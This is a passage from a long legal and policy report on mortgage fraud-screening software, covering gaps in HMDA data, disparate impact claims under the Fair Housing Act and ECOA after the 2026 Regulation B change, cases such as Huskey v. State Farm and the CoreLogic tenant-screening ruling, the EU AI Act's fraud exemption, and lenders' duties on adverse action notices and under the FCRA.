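Studies that count only denials miss applications that lenders closed as incomplete. Looking only at denials, Horowitz and colleagues found that lenders cited incomplete applications no more often for applicants of color than for similar white applicants. But lenders closed Asian applicants' files as incomplete about twice as often as white applicants' files. HMDA records for withdrawn and closed applications lack credit scores and debt ratios, so researchers cannot adjust for these factors as they can with denials. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) is a better starting point because it treats incomplete files, withdrawals and denials as separate outcomes in an analysis of over 37 million applications.

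Lenders also gave only one reason for about 85% of the denials in the Minneapolis sample, so a lender that denied someone for a high debt ratio and a suspicious pay stub might report only the debt ratio. The data include age, but these studies compared racial and ethnic groups, so they don't show whether older mortgage applicants face the kind of excess suspicion that the bank account experiments found.

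### A field for fraud flags

The simplest fix would be to add two fields, one for whether fraud screening flagged the application and one for whether the lender cleared the flag, confirmed it or never settled it. There is precedent for this in the requirement, in force since 2018, that lenders report which automated underwriting system they used and what it recommended. Bhutta and colleagues needed that information for their study.

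An invented example shows what the fields would add. A lender has 8,000 white and 2,000 Asian applicants.

| | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Flag cleared | 360 | 170 |
| Denied for unverifiable information | 20 | 15 |
| Withdrew with the flag unsettled | 20 | 15 |

Today's data would show only the 35 denials, and Asian applicants would seem three times as likely as white applicants to fail verification. The new fields would show all 600 flags. Cleared flags are nearly all mistakes, and 8.5% of Asian applicants had one, a little under twice the 4.5% rate for white applicants. With other numbers, the denials could hide a gap instead of exaggerating one.

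The fields would still not show whether the 70 people with unsettled flags were honest. A regulator could find out by checking the disputed facts in a random sample of such files, including the withdrawn ones, with employers or against tax records. If the checks confirmed the facts for 80% of the Asian applicants and 50% of the white ones, the lender would be giving up too easily on verifying honest Asian applicants.

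A cheaper check would be to see what happened to these applicants afterwards. HMDA data don't link applications from the same person, so a denial by one lender and an approval by another a month later appear as two unrelated records. Regulators already link mortgages to borrowers' credit histories in a separate database, and could try the same with denials for unverifiable information. Frequent approvals elsewhere would suggest that the first lender was too suspicious, though the second lender might have missed a fraud.

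Lenders would probably object to the cost and to publishing anything that helped fraudsters learn which applications get flagged. A public flag could also hurt an honest applicant if someone worked out whose record it was. The CFPB could avoid both disclosure problems by keeping the fields confidential, as it already does with credit scores, and publishing only totals by group.

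## Disparate impact claims against fraud algorithms after the 2026 change to Regulation B

Even if lenders reported fraud flags by race, and one lender's records showed it wrongly flagged Asian applicants almost twice as often as white applicants, that gap alone would not make its software illegal. An applicant or a government agency would still have to win a disparate impact claim. Since July 2026, the CFPB has officially held that ECOA does not allow such claims. The Fair Housing Act still does, so a flagged mortgage applicant is in a better position than someone applying for a credit card or car loan.

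### The three steps of a claim

A HUD regulation under the Fair Housing Act divides a disparate impact claim into three steps, which a federal appeals court applied in the Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026):

1. The person suing must prove that a particular practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
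3. If the defendant succeeds, the person suing can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

The home-made pay stubs from an earlier section show how this might work for a fraud model. Suppose a lender's software flags any stub that does not match a known payroll company. All the numbers are invented.

| | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
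| Honest applicants | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 (3%) | 80 (8%) |
| Wrongly flagged only because of a home-made stub | 30 | 50 |
| Wrongly flagged if the lender phones the employer before raising the flag | 93 (2.3%) | 35 (3.5%) |

At the first step, a Hispanic applicant would point out that the algorithm wrongly flagged 8% of Hispanic applicants and 3% of white applicants. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large among 5,000 people. At a lender with only 200 white and 50 Hispanic applicants, the same rates would mean wrong flags for six white and four Hispanic applicants. That gap could easily be due to chance, so claims against small lenders are harder to prove.

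The applicant must also connect the gap to a practice. In *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 case in which the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, the Court warned that defendants are not liable for racial disparities they did not create. The lender might blame the employers who produce untidy stubs, but this defense is not very strong because the lender's own rule turned an untidy stub into a fraud review. Appeals courts disagree about how strict a causation requirement the Supreme Court intended, so the same evidence might be enough in only some parts of the country.

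At the second step, nobody would dispute that preventing fraud is a legitimate interest, but the lender also has to justify the practice. If the stub rule had exposed four forgeries, the lender could say that the rule had prevented four repurchases, worth $180,000 at the $45,000 loss assumed earlier. If the rule had never exposed any, the lender would struggle to justify it, even if the fraud score as a whole worked well. Cotality's claim that 60% of fraud falls in the top tenth of scores would not help much, because it does not show what one alert contributes or how the score performs on this lender's customers.

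The phone call would matter at the third step. It removes nine in ten of the wrong flags that home-made pay stubs cause and shrinks the gap from 5 percentage points to about 1.2. Lenders usually confirm a borrower's job before closing anyway, so they would mainly change when they do it. The lender could object that a forger may supply a friend's phone number, but the applicant should win if looking up the employer's number independently would expose the same four forgeries.

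The applicant must prove that a better practice exists, but only the lender or its vendor can test one. An outsider can suggest a phone call, but not a different set of model inputs or a fairer model from a search like those described earlier. In practice, the applicant's ability to prove this depends on how much information the court orders the defendant to hand over.

### Huskey v. State Farm

No US court appears to have decided whether a mortgage fraud model has an unlawful disparate impact. The nearest case concerns homeowners insurance. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022, and Riian Wynn later joined the case. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that State Farm uses machine learning to separate potentially fraudulent or complex insurance claims from simple ones, and that the software sends Black customers' claims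 for extra scrutiny more often.

According to the complaint, a storm in March 2022 tore the roof membrane off a row of four attached townhomes, and Wynn and a white neighbor, who also had a State Farm policy, filed claims the same day. The complaint alleges that State Farm asked Wynn for documents, estimates and inspections that it did not request from the neighbor, and that Wynn's claim took about three months longer.

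The complaint's statistics come from a 2021 YouGov survey of State Farm customers in six Midwestern states, 648 of them white and 151 Black.

| | White | Black | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received payment within a month | 39% | 30% | Under 5% |
| Had to supply extra paperwork | 46% | 64% | Under 1% |
| Needed three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% | Under 10% |

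A fraud flag burdens an honest mortgage applicant with delay, paperwork and phone calls. The paperwork gap is large enough to take seriously, but the survey could not record whether software had flagged anybody, and the complaint does not mention any adjustment for the type of damage or the size of the claim. If Black customers' homes were older, for example, their claims might have needed more inspections for reasons unrelated to an algorithm.

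State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (2023), Judge Virginia Kendall had to assume that the allegations were true and decide whether they would violate the Fair Housing Act. The plaintiffs relied on three provisions:

- **Section 3604(a)** bans making a home unavailable because of race. This claim failed because neither plaintiff had adequately alleged that State Farm's conduct forced them to move out.
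- **Section 3604(b)** bans discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home. This claim survived. Lenders require borrowers to insure the house, so the judge treated insurance as a service connected with the sale, and held that the connection continues after the buyer moves in.
- **Section 3605** bans discrimination by businesses that make or buy home loans or provide "other financial assistance" for housing. This claim failed because an earlier appeals court decision, binding on Kendall, had held that insurance is not financial assistance. The appeals court compared it to a loaf of bread, which a supermarket sells at full price and nobody calls "food assistance".

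The claim against State Farm under Section 3605 failed, but that section best fits a mortgage lender. It expressly covers "the making or purchasing of loans" for buying, building or repairing a home, so a mortgage applicant would not need to argue by analogy. The word "purchasing" also seems to cover Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The section bans discrimination both in making a loan available and in its terms or conditions. A denied applicant could use the first ban. An applicant who got the loan after supplying two extra years of tax returns could try the second, though a lender would reply that a request for documents is not a term of the loan.

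A mortgage lender would also lack State Farm's defense under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which generally keeps federal laws that do not specifically concern insurance from interfering with a state's insurance regulation. Kendall found no such interference at that stage, but no equivalent law protects mortgage lenders from the Fair Housing Act.

The judge then found that the complaint described a plausible disparate impact. The survey was the evidence of a disparity, and the challenged practice was the use of algorithms. To link the two, the judge accepted general allegations that machine learning, and antifraud software especially, is prone to bias. This standard is low, as it should be for plaintiffs who have not yet seen any internal records. A mortgage applicant could probably meet it with the evidence on verification denials and on age bias in bank account models, but would need evidence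 about the lender's own software to win at trial.

Huskey and Wynn have struggled to get that evidence. In February 2024 a magistrate judge limited the first round of evidence-gathering to any tools State Farm uses to screen out potentially fraudulent or complex claims. In the order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, the judge wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". The court also put on hold the plaintiffs' subpoenas to companies including Salesforce, Duck Creek and Verisk. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm's request for a protective order and denied the plaintiffs' motion to compel more disclosure.

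As of February 2026, more than three years after Huskey sued, the two sides were still exchanging evidence. No court had decided whether State Farm's software treats Black customers worse or whether the case could proceed on behalf of all of them.

A mortgage applicant might get further and faster with such a claim. Products such as LoanSafe are sold publicly, underwriters can record how they cleared each alert, and lenders hold data on applicants' race. A lender would therefore find it harder to be unsure which product it uses or to argue that nobody could measure the racial gap. The applicant's main difficulty would come earlier, in finding out that a fraud flag had caused the problem.

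### Suing the company that made the software

A vendor may supply the same fraud score to many lenders, so one successful claim against a vendor could change more decisions than a claim against a single lender. The CoreLogic ruling of February 2026 makes it harder for claims against vendors to succeed.

The defendant was CoreLogic's tenant-screening business, not its mortgage fraud business. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her building in Connecticut after an accident left him with a brain injury. In April 2016 the property manager, WinnResidential, rejected his application because a CoreLogic tool called CrimSAFE had found a criminal record. Arroyo learned eight months later that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. The charge was no longer pending by the following April, and Mikhail moved in in June 2017.

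Arroyo argued that rejecting tenants over criminal records falls more heavily on Hispanic applicants, and that CoreLogic had made this possible. WinnResidential said it did not know the exact details behind its rejections because it trusted CoreLogic's reports, while the rejection letter stated that CoreLogic had not made the decision.

The trial judge had treated CoreLogic as outside the Fair Housing Act. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that the Act excludes no type of defendant, so a software company can be liable in principle. But the person suing must show that the defendant's conduct led directly to the harm, without another party's independent decision in between. WinnResidential had chosen which offenses mattered, how many years back to search, which employees saw the full report, and whether to reject anyone. CoreLogic had also told it, in a default message, to verify that the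 records applied to the applicant. The court concluded that WinnResidential, not CoreLogic, had caused the rejection.

A fraud vendor would make the same argument, and the parallel is close. The lender sets the threshold, an underwriter reviews the file, and the vendor warns that alerts are not proof of fraud. But there are two differences that might persuade a court to rule the other way:

- **Who decides what counts against the applicant.** WinnResidential picked the offenses from a menu. A lender that buys a fraud score can move the threshold, but the vendor's model decides which patterns are suspicious. The court stressed that the policies Arroyo challenged "did not originate with CoreLogic", and a fraud vendor could not easily claim this about its own model.
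- **What the tool reports.** CrimSAFE passed on records that the court regarded as accurate. A fraud score is the vendor's own estimate, and it may depend on other lenders' mistaken suspicions.

The claim would be even stronger against a vendor whose client rejected everyone with a score over 900 without review. Arroyo had argued that a biased adviser can be responsible for a decision-maker's choice. The court replied that this theory applies only when the decision-maker acts as a "mere conduit", and that WinnResidential had not done so.

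One earlier case supports the distinction. Massachusetts tenants sued SafeRent Solutions, formerly CoreLogic's tenant-screening business, over a score that its own algorithm calculated. A trial judge let the case go ahead in 2023, and SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. The Second Circuit's ruling binds federal courts only in Connecticut, New York and Vermont, so a similar case in Massachusetts could still succeed.

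The Second Circuit also ruled that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a nonprofit that had joined the suit, had no right to bring it. An organization must have suffered an injury of its own, and spending money to investigate and oppose a company's product does not count as one. Whitford (2026) wrote in *US group-standing concept takes fresh blow in CoreLogic tenant algorithm appeal* that consumer groups have "an increasingly narrow path to victory" in federal court.

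This part of the ruling may protect fraud models more than the part about vendors does. An applicant who gets a letter about unverifiable information cannot compare it with other people's letters, but a fair housing group might notice a pattern among dozens of clients. Such a group can still help an applicant sue. It might also be able to sue on its own behalf if the software interfered with a service it provides, such as counseling home buyers, because the Supreme Court allowed a housing counseling organization to sue on those grounds in 1982.

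Lenders get no comparable protection. The lender makes the decision, so the harm follows directly from its conduct, and it can be liable for a disparity that comes from a model it did not build. Lenders therefore have a reason to ask vendors for error rates by group before signing a contract.

### The CFPB's argument about ECOA

From 1977 until July 2026, Regulation B stated that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. The official commentary added that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be challenged on this basis. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22, deleted the commentary passage and replaced the regulation's sentence with a statement that ECOA does not recognize the effects test. The change took effect on July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's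 *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

The change followed an April 2025 executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

The CFPB's argument is mainly about ECOA's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its wording refers to the results of actions as well as the motives for them, provided this reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act meets this test because it bans practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, whatever the motive. ECOA bans creditors from discriminating against an applicant "on the basis of" race, age and other protected characteristics. The CFPB found nothing about consequences in that phrase or elsewhere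 in ECOA. It argued that the original drafters of Regulation B had relied entirely on what congressional committees wrote about the law, without asking whether the law's own words supported that reading.

The CFPB also argued that fear of disparate impact claims may lead a lender to design its policies around race, which ECOA is supposed to prevent, or to avoid new and cheaper methods because it cannot predict their effect on each group.

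Opponents of the 2026 rule have good historical arguments. The Senate committee that reported on the 1976 version of ECOA wrote that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", citing *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. The Federal Reserve added the effects test to Regulation B in 1977, and it remained there for nearly 50 years. During that time Congress amended ECOA and, in 2010, gave the CFPB the job of writing its rules, without objecting to the test. In 2015 the Supreme Court gave weight to the fact that Congress had amended the Fair Housing Act in 1988 without rejecting the appeals courts' acceptance of disparate impact. The same argument is weaker for ECOA, because Congress left alone a regulation rather than a long line of appeals court decisions.

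Those who argue that ECOA covers disparate impact can also point to the wording of section 3605 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending. Like ECOA, section 3605 does not contain the phrase "otherwise make unavailable". It bans discriminating "because of race", much as ECOA bans discriminating "on the basis of" race, yet *Inclusive Communities* treated it as covering disparate impact. The Court relied partly on a 1979 case that had read "discriminate" the same way in a school funding law.

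The CFPB replies that both of those provisions appear alongside others that refer to effects, while ECOA has no such provision. The legal dispute probably depends mainly on whether this reply succeeds. If "discriminate" can include unintended effects when the context supports that reading, a court has to decide whether the 1976 committee report and 50 years of practice count as context. A judge who gives the most weight to text will probably agree with the CFPB, and the current Supreme Court leans toward that approach.

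Past court rulings are also in dispute. The CFPB suggested that no court had made "a specific holding" on whether ECOA allows these claims. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Finalizes Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed* (2026) describes the rule as conflicting with several judicial decisions, and trial judges allowed ECOA disparate impact claims against mortgage lenders in the years around the financial crisis. The two positions can be reconciled because judges tended to rely on Regulation B or on the committee reports without closely analyzing ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and Husch Blackwell notes that no appeals court has ruled out such claims.

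### How far the new rule binds courts and lenders

A private applicant can still sue under ECOA and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading of the law. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges interpret unclear laws themselves instead of deferring to an agency. The CFPB acknowledged that courts have the final say. Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

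The applicant would also have to overcome ECOA's protection for lenders that act in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB rule, which applies even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that stopped in August 2026 checking its fraud model for unequal effects would surely claim this protection. The applicant could answer that the rule does not require lenders to do anything, so ignoring a disparity is not an act "in conformity" with it. No court seems to have decided this question for the new rule.

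The lawsuit by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group challenges the rule itself. Many commenters who opposed the proposal also raised procedural complaints, such as a 30-day comment period that ran over Thanksgiving and a lack of explanation for reversing 50 years of practice. If a court struck down the rule for one of those reasons, the old sentence about the effects test would return to Regulation B. Lenders could then no longer rely on the new rule, but judges would still have to decide whether ECOA's own words support the old sentence, so winning the lawsuit might achieve less than it seems.

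For now, the CFPB is not going to bring disparate impact cases. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau told Congress in the spring that it no longer uses disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. A future CFPB could change course again, and ECOA generally allows five years to sue, so a careful lender has some reason to keep testing its models.

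### What still protects a mortgage applicant

According to Financial Services Perspectives, the rule does not change the ban on intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a proxy. The Citibank case would therefore have the same outcome today.

When a machine learning model uses a proxy for a protected trait, often nobody chose that proxy. If a model learns by itself that customers of a certain small bank are risky, and most of those customers are Armenian, there may be no discriminatory intent to prove. Disparate impact was the main way to challenge such a model, so the 2026 change matters more for software than for human reviewers. Many opponents made this point in their comments to the CFPB.

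For home loans, the effect of the rule depends heavily on which group the software wrongly flags.

| What happens | ECOA, as the CFPB now reads it | Fair Housing Act |
|---|---|---|
| An underwriter demands extra papers because an applicant was born in Nigeria | Illegal | Illegal |
| An alert uses the applicant's age to judge whether their income is plausible | Possibly illegal, depending on Regulation B's rules on age | Does not cover age |
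| A neutral rule on pay stubs catches many more honest Hispanic applicants | Allowed | Illegal if it fails the three steps |
| A neutral rule on moving to a cheaper home catches many more honest retirees | Allowed | Does not cover age |
| A neutral rule on types of income catches many more honest people on public assistance | Allowed | Does not cover public assistance |

The retired teacher moving to Florida is therefore among the people who lost the most protection. The alert about buying a cheaper house in a new state does not use age, so there is no disparate treatment, and the Fair Housing Act does not cover age. Yet the evidence of bias in fraud models is strongest for age, in both the bank account experiments and the British benefit model. Unless a court rejects the CFPB's reading of ECOA, no federal law gives the teacher a disparate impact claim.

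Disparate impact claims based on race and national origin are more secure because the Supreme Court interpreted the Fair Housing Act to allow them, and a regulator cannot overrule the Court. HUD's proposal to delete its disparate impact regulation was still pending in August. If HUD adopts it, applicants will keep the right to sue but lose the official statement of who has to prove what. Judges would have to rely on earlier decisions for the three steps of proof, and some might make the first step harder to meet. HUD is also subject to the 2025 executive order, so most new cases will probably have to come from applicants and states. The Fair Housing Act gives applicants two years to file a lawsuit, which is short for someone who may not know that software was involved.

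State law can fill some of the gaps. New York bans age discrimination in credit. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules that cover lending and automated tools. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that it had not tested its automated underwriting for disparate impact on Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants. That case concerned predictions of repayment rather than fraud, but the same state laws could apply to a fraud model that turned away honest applicants. A lender operating nationally may therefore still need to test its model for the strictest states, while an applicant in a state without such a law has to rely on the Fair Housing Act.

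### Laws that exempt fraud detection

Neither ECOA nor the Fair Housing Act exempts fraud screening, but some newer AI laws do. The most important is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which puts its main obligations on "high-risk" systems. The high-risk list includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, but excludes AI used to detect financial fraud.

The developer of a high-risk credit model must manage its risks, examine the training data for possible bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. A lender that uses one must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Because of the exception, the developer of a fraud model has none of these duties under the high-risk rules, even if its flag ends an application as surely as a poor credit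 score would. The high-risk obligations were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

The Act classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to evaluate whether someone qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits, with no exception for fraud detection. A model like Amsterdam's would probably fall under the high-risk rules, but a European bank could use the same method, with the same error rates, to screen mortgage applications for fraud without being subject to those rules.

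There are reasonable arguments for the exemption. Detailed explanations could teach fraudsters which patterns to avoid. Criminals change their methods quickly, and a company that must redo its paperwork for every update will respond more slowly. Fraud detection also protects customers, including victims of identity theft. Even with the exemption, European equality law still prohibits discrimination, and data protection rules still restrict purely automated decisions with serious effects.

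The argument about secrecy does not support an exemption this broad, though. Testing a model for bias and keeping records for a regulator reveal nothing to fraudsters. DWP withheld its model's inputs but still published how often it flagged each age group. A narrower exemption could have excused companies from explaining individual flags to applicants while still requiring them to test. The argument about speed is better, but a lender that can retrain its model every month can also compare error rates that often.

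The exemption also gives companies a reason to call a model a fraud detector. A vendor might count early payment default as a sign of fraud, but a model trained on that label would largely predict who runs out of money, as a credit score does. The Act's introductory text, which helps courts interpret it, describes the exempt systems more narrowly, as those that EU law provides for to detect fraud in financial services. A court could use this description to treat a credit score labeled as a fraud detector as high-risk, but the exemption itself has no such limit.

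The AI Act that Colorado passed in 2024 took a better approach. It exempted antifraud technology that does not use facial recognition, but only if the technology neither makes a consequential decision, such as one on a home loan, nor is a substantial factor in making it. A tool that only suggested which files to read first might have qualified, but one whose flag led the lender to deny the loan would not have. The state postponed the Act before it took effect, so courts had no chance to decide the common case in between, where a fraud flag leads to three weeks of questions and the applicant gives up.

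## What a lender must tell an applicant it suspects of fraud

Discrimination law does little for applicants who never learn that a fraud flag affected their application. Their best clue is usually the adverse action notice that follows a denial. ECOA and Regulation B require this notice even when the lender suspects fraud. A separate credit reporting law adds duties when an outside company supplied information, and a secrecy rule limits what a lender can say about reports to the government.

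### When the lender owes a notice

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. An application is complete once the lender has everything it normally considers, so a fraud review can delay the deadline. If the lender is still waiting for an employer to confirm a job, it can argue that the 30 days have not started. But Regulation B requires reasonable diligence in collecting such information, so the lender cannot neglect the application.

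If the notice only explains the right to ask for reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has another 30 days to answer. This can be too slow for a home buyer. Suppose an application is complete on June 3 and the lender sends a denial without reasons on July 3. If the applicant asks for the reasons on July 5, the lender has until August 4 to answer. If the purchase contract required closing by July 15, the applicant has lost the house before learning why the lender denied the application.

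Many wrongly flagged applicants never get a notice. If the underwriter clears the flag after three weeks and the lender makes the loan, there is no denial to explain. Lenders also don't owe a notice to an applicant who expressly withdraws, so a lender doesn't have to put its suspicion in writing if the applicant withdraws because a loan officer suggested it "to keep things simple". Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give the whole notice orally.

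### Incomplete applications

If the lender needs something that the applicant can supply, it can send a notice of incompleteness instead of a denial, listing the missing information and setting a reasonable deadline. The CFPB's *Sample Form C-6* (2022) has a blank for the list and warns that the lender will stop considering the request if the deadline passes. If the applicant meets the deadline, the lender must evaluate the application again. If it then denies the loan, it must send a notice that either gives its reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them, according to *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* in Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication. If the applicant does not respond, the lender has no further obligation.

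For an honest applicant with a disputed pay stub, the best outcome can be a request for better evidence before the lender decides. A letter asking for "a signed statement from your employer's payroll company by June 20" is more useful to that applicant than even a fully explained denial.

A lender can also misuse this route, because an underwriter who already believes that a pay stub is forged might find it less awkward to call the file incomplete. Under the CFPB's official comments on Regulation B (*Comment for 1002.9*), a lender that denies a loan when the file already contains enough information for a decision must send the applicant the usual notice and cannot give "incomplete application" as the reason. But an outsider would have difficulty proving that the underwriter already had enough information.

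### How specific the reasons must be

The reasons the lender gives must be specific and include the main ones. Citing its internal standards or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying credit score is not enough. "Your fraud score was too high" should fail because it too leaves the applicant with nothing to correct.

The reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". How this applies to a fraud flag depends on how the lender used it:

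| How the lender decided | What the reasons must cover |
|---|---|
| It automatically denies any application with a document marked as altered | That specific factor |
| The software scored the application and the lender denied it because of the score | The factors in the score |
| The software only sent the file to an underwriter, who made the decision | The factors the underwriter reviewed |
| The score put the file in a gray area, and the underwriter denied it after a review | Factors from both the score and the review |

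The comments were written for credit scores, so a lender could argue about how some of them apply to a fraud score, but the general accuracy requirement covers any denial.

The rule does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the CFPB says a notice may list "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". By analogy, a lender might have to disclose that it doubted a pay stub's authenticity, but not that the font made it suspicious.

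The sample denial notice in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has a checklist of reasons that includes "credit application incomplete", "unable to verify employment" and "unable to verify income", but not fraud or altered documents. The checklist also has a line for other reasons. Under a passage of the appendix quoted by Docutech, a supplier of loan documents, lenders should change the list if it omits their usual reasons. A lender that regularly denies loans over suspicious documents should therefore add that reason.

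### The circulars on algorithms and checklists

The CFPB has published two circulars explaining how it reads the law on notices for decisions that involve complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender had to give specific reasons even if its algorithm was too complex for it to identify them. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, the lender could not instead give a generic statement that the applicant had not met its proprietary standards.

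Under the second, released in September 2023 and published as the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), lenders could not simply tick the closest item on the checklist if it did not reflect the real reason. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) answered the question of whether lenders could rely on the checklist with "in many circumstances, no". In one of the circular's examples, a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped or what they bought. "Purchasing history" would probably be too general an explanation, as American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* also reported.

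The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, which the law firm Morgan Lewis updated in April 2026, still listed both as withdrawn. The bureau objected to guidance in general. It argued that guidance going beyond the law was improper, and that lawful guidance should return only if it reduced the burden of compliance, according to Krieg DeVault, another law firm.

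After the withdrawal, Regulation B still bans vague reasons, and its official comments still require that reasons match the factors the lender actually considered. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes in the 2026 rewrite of the regulation, none of which concerned notices. The withdrawal did remove the CFPB's explanation of how the rules apply to algorithms, which lenders could consult and applicants could quote in complaints.

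*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a July 2026 trade magazine column, reports that the CFPB issued a "Circular 2026-03", dated May 5, 2026. Under the circular as described there, lenders remain responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons for adverse action even if their model is proprietary or uninterpretable. Liput runs a company that sells fraud prevention tools to lenders.

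This circular probably does not exist. There appears to be no other public trace of it, and its number and content closely match Circular 2022-03, which the CFPB had withdrawn a year earlier. Law firms covered the bureau's other changes to fair lending policy in detail and would probably have noticed if it had reissued the guidance. The column's advice is still sound because Regulation B requires the same thing, but a lender should cite the regulation instead of the circular.

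### When an outside company supplied the information

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 regulates companies that collect information about people and sell it to lenders, employers and others. The law calls these companies, which include the three big credit bureaus, consumer reporting agencies, and it calls the reports they sell consumer reports.

The applicant's rights depend on where the damaging information came from:

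| Source of the information | What the lender must do | What the applicant can do |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file | Name the company, give its contact details and explain that it did not make the decision | Get a free copy and dispute errors with the company |
| Another outside source, such as an employer on the phone | Disclose the right to ask what kind of information it was | Ask in writing within 60 days |
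| The lender's own examination of the file | Nothing under the FCRA | Rely on the reasons that ECOA requires |

PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) makes the same point about rental history: a borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. For example, if a payroll database wrongly shows that a nurse left a job in March, the nurse can dispute the record, and the database company usually has 30 days to investigate. If a receptionist makes the same mistake on the phone, the nurse has to sort it out with the lender.

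An FCRA notice does not replace the statement of reasons that ECOA requires. According to the CFPB's comments, a lender that tells an applicant it used a credit report has not given a specific reason for denying the loan.

### Whether a fraud score is a consumer report

An applicant can find out which company produced a fraud score or a verdict on a document, and dispute the information behind it, only if the score or verdict is a consumer report. Courts do not seem to have settled whether mortgage fraud products are consumer reports.

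The law defines a consumer report as a communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. The agency's customer must use it, or the agency must expect or intend it to be used, as a factor in deciding the person's eligibility for credit, employment or certain other purposes. A consumer reporting agency is a company that, for a fee, regularly collects or evaluates information about consumers to supply such reports.

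A fraud score built from many lenders' records seems to fit the definition of a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). The vendor collects and evaluates information about applicants, a prediction that someone lied bears on their character, and lenders buy the score when deciding on loans. In *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), a federal appeals court applied the FCRA to a similar warning. A credit report sent to a car dealer carried an alert that the buyer's name resembled one on a government list of traffickers and terrorists, and the court rejected TransUnion's argument that the alert was not part of the consumer report. The ruling may not extend to fraud vendors, because TransUnion was already a consumer reporting agency and a fraud vendor may not be one.

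Vendors have two main replies, each with support from an appeals court in 2019:

- **The vendor did not intend to supply consumer reports.** In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters*, the Second Circuit held that a company must specifically intend this to be a consumer reporting agency. Thomson Reuters had forbidden customers to use its database for decisions about eligibility, so it was not one. Vendors of fraud and identity data often put similar terms in their contracts.
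- **The vendor only supplied a tool.** In *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae*, a couple had trouble refinancing because Fannie Mae's underwriting software treated an earlier short sale as a foreclosure. The Ninth Circuit held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because the lender was the one using the software to evaluate the couple.

The first reply is weaker for a product made for mortgage lenders. Thomson Reuters' database had many uses, but a mortgage fraud score has hardly any purpose except to help decide what to do with a mortgage application. The vendor could say that the score only determines which files to check, and that the lender judges eligibility by what the check finds. This argument is good if lenders use the score that way, but poor if some of them deny every application that scores over 900.

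The second reply is strong for software that examines only the pay stub the lender uploads. It is much weaker for a score that draws on other lenders' suspicions, because the vendor then adds information about the applicant that the lender did not have. A pooled fraud score is probably a consumer report when lenders use it to turn people down, while a stand-alone document checker probably is not.

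In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule that could have clarified part of this. It would have treated companies that sell certain data, such as people's income or credit history, as consumer reporting agencies regardless of how their customers used the data. The CFPB withdrew the proposal on May 15, 2025. Three days earlier it had withdrawn an opinion that matching people to records by name alone was not accurate enough under the FCRA. That opinion could have helped an applicant whom a watch list had confused with someone else.

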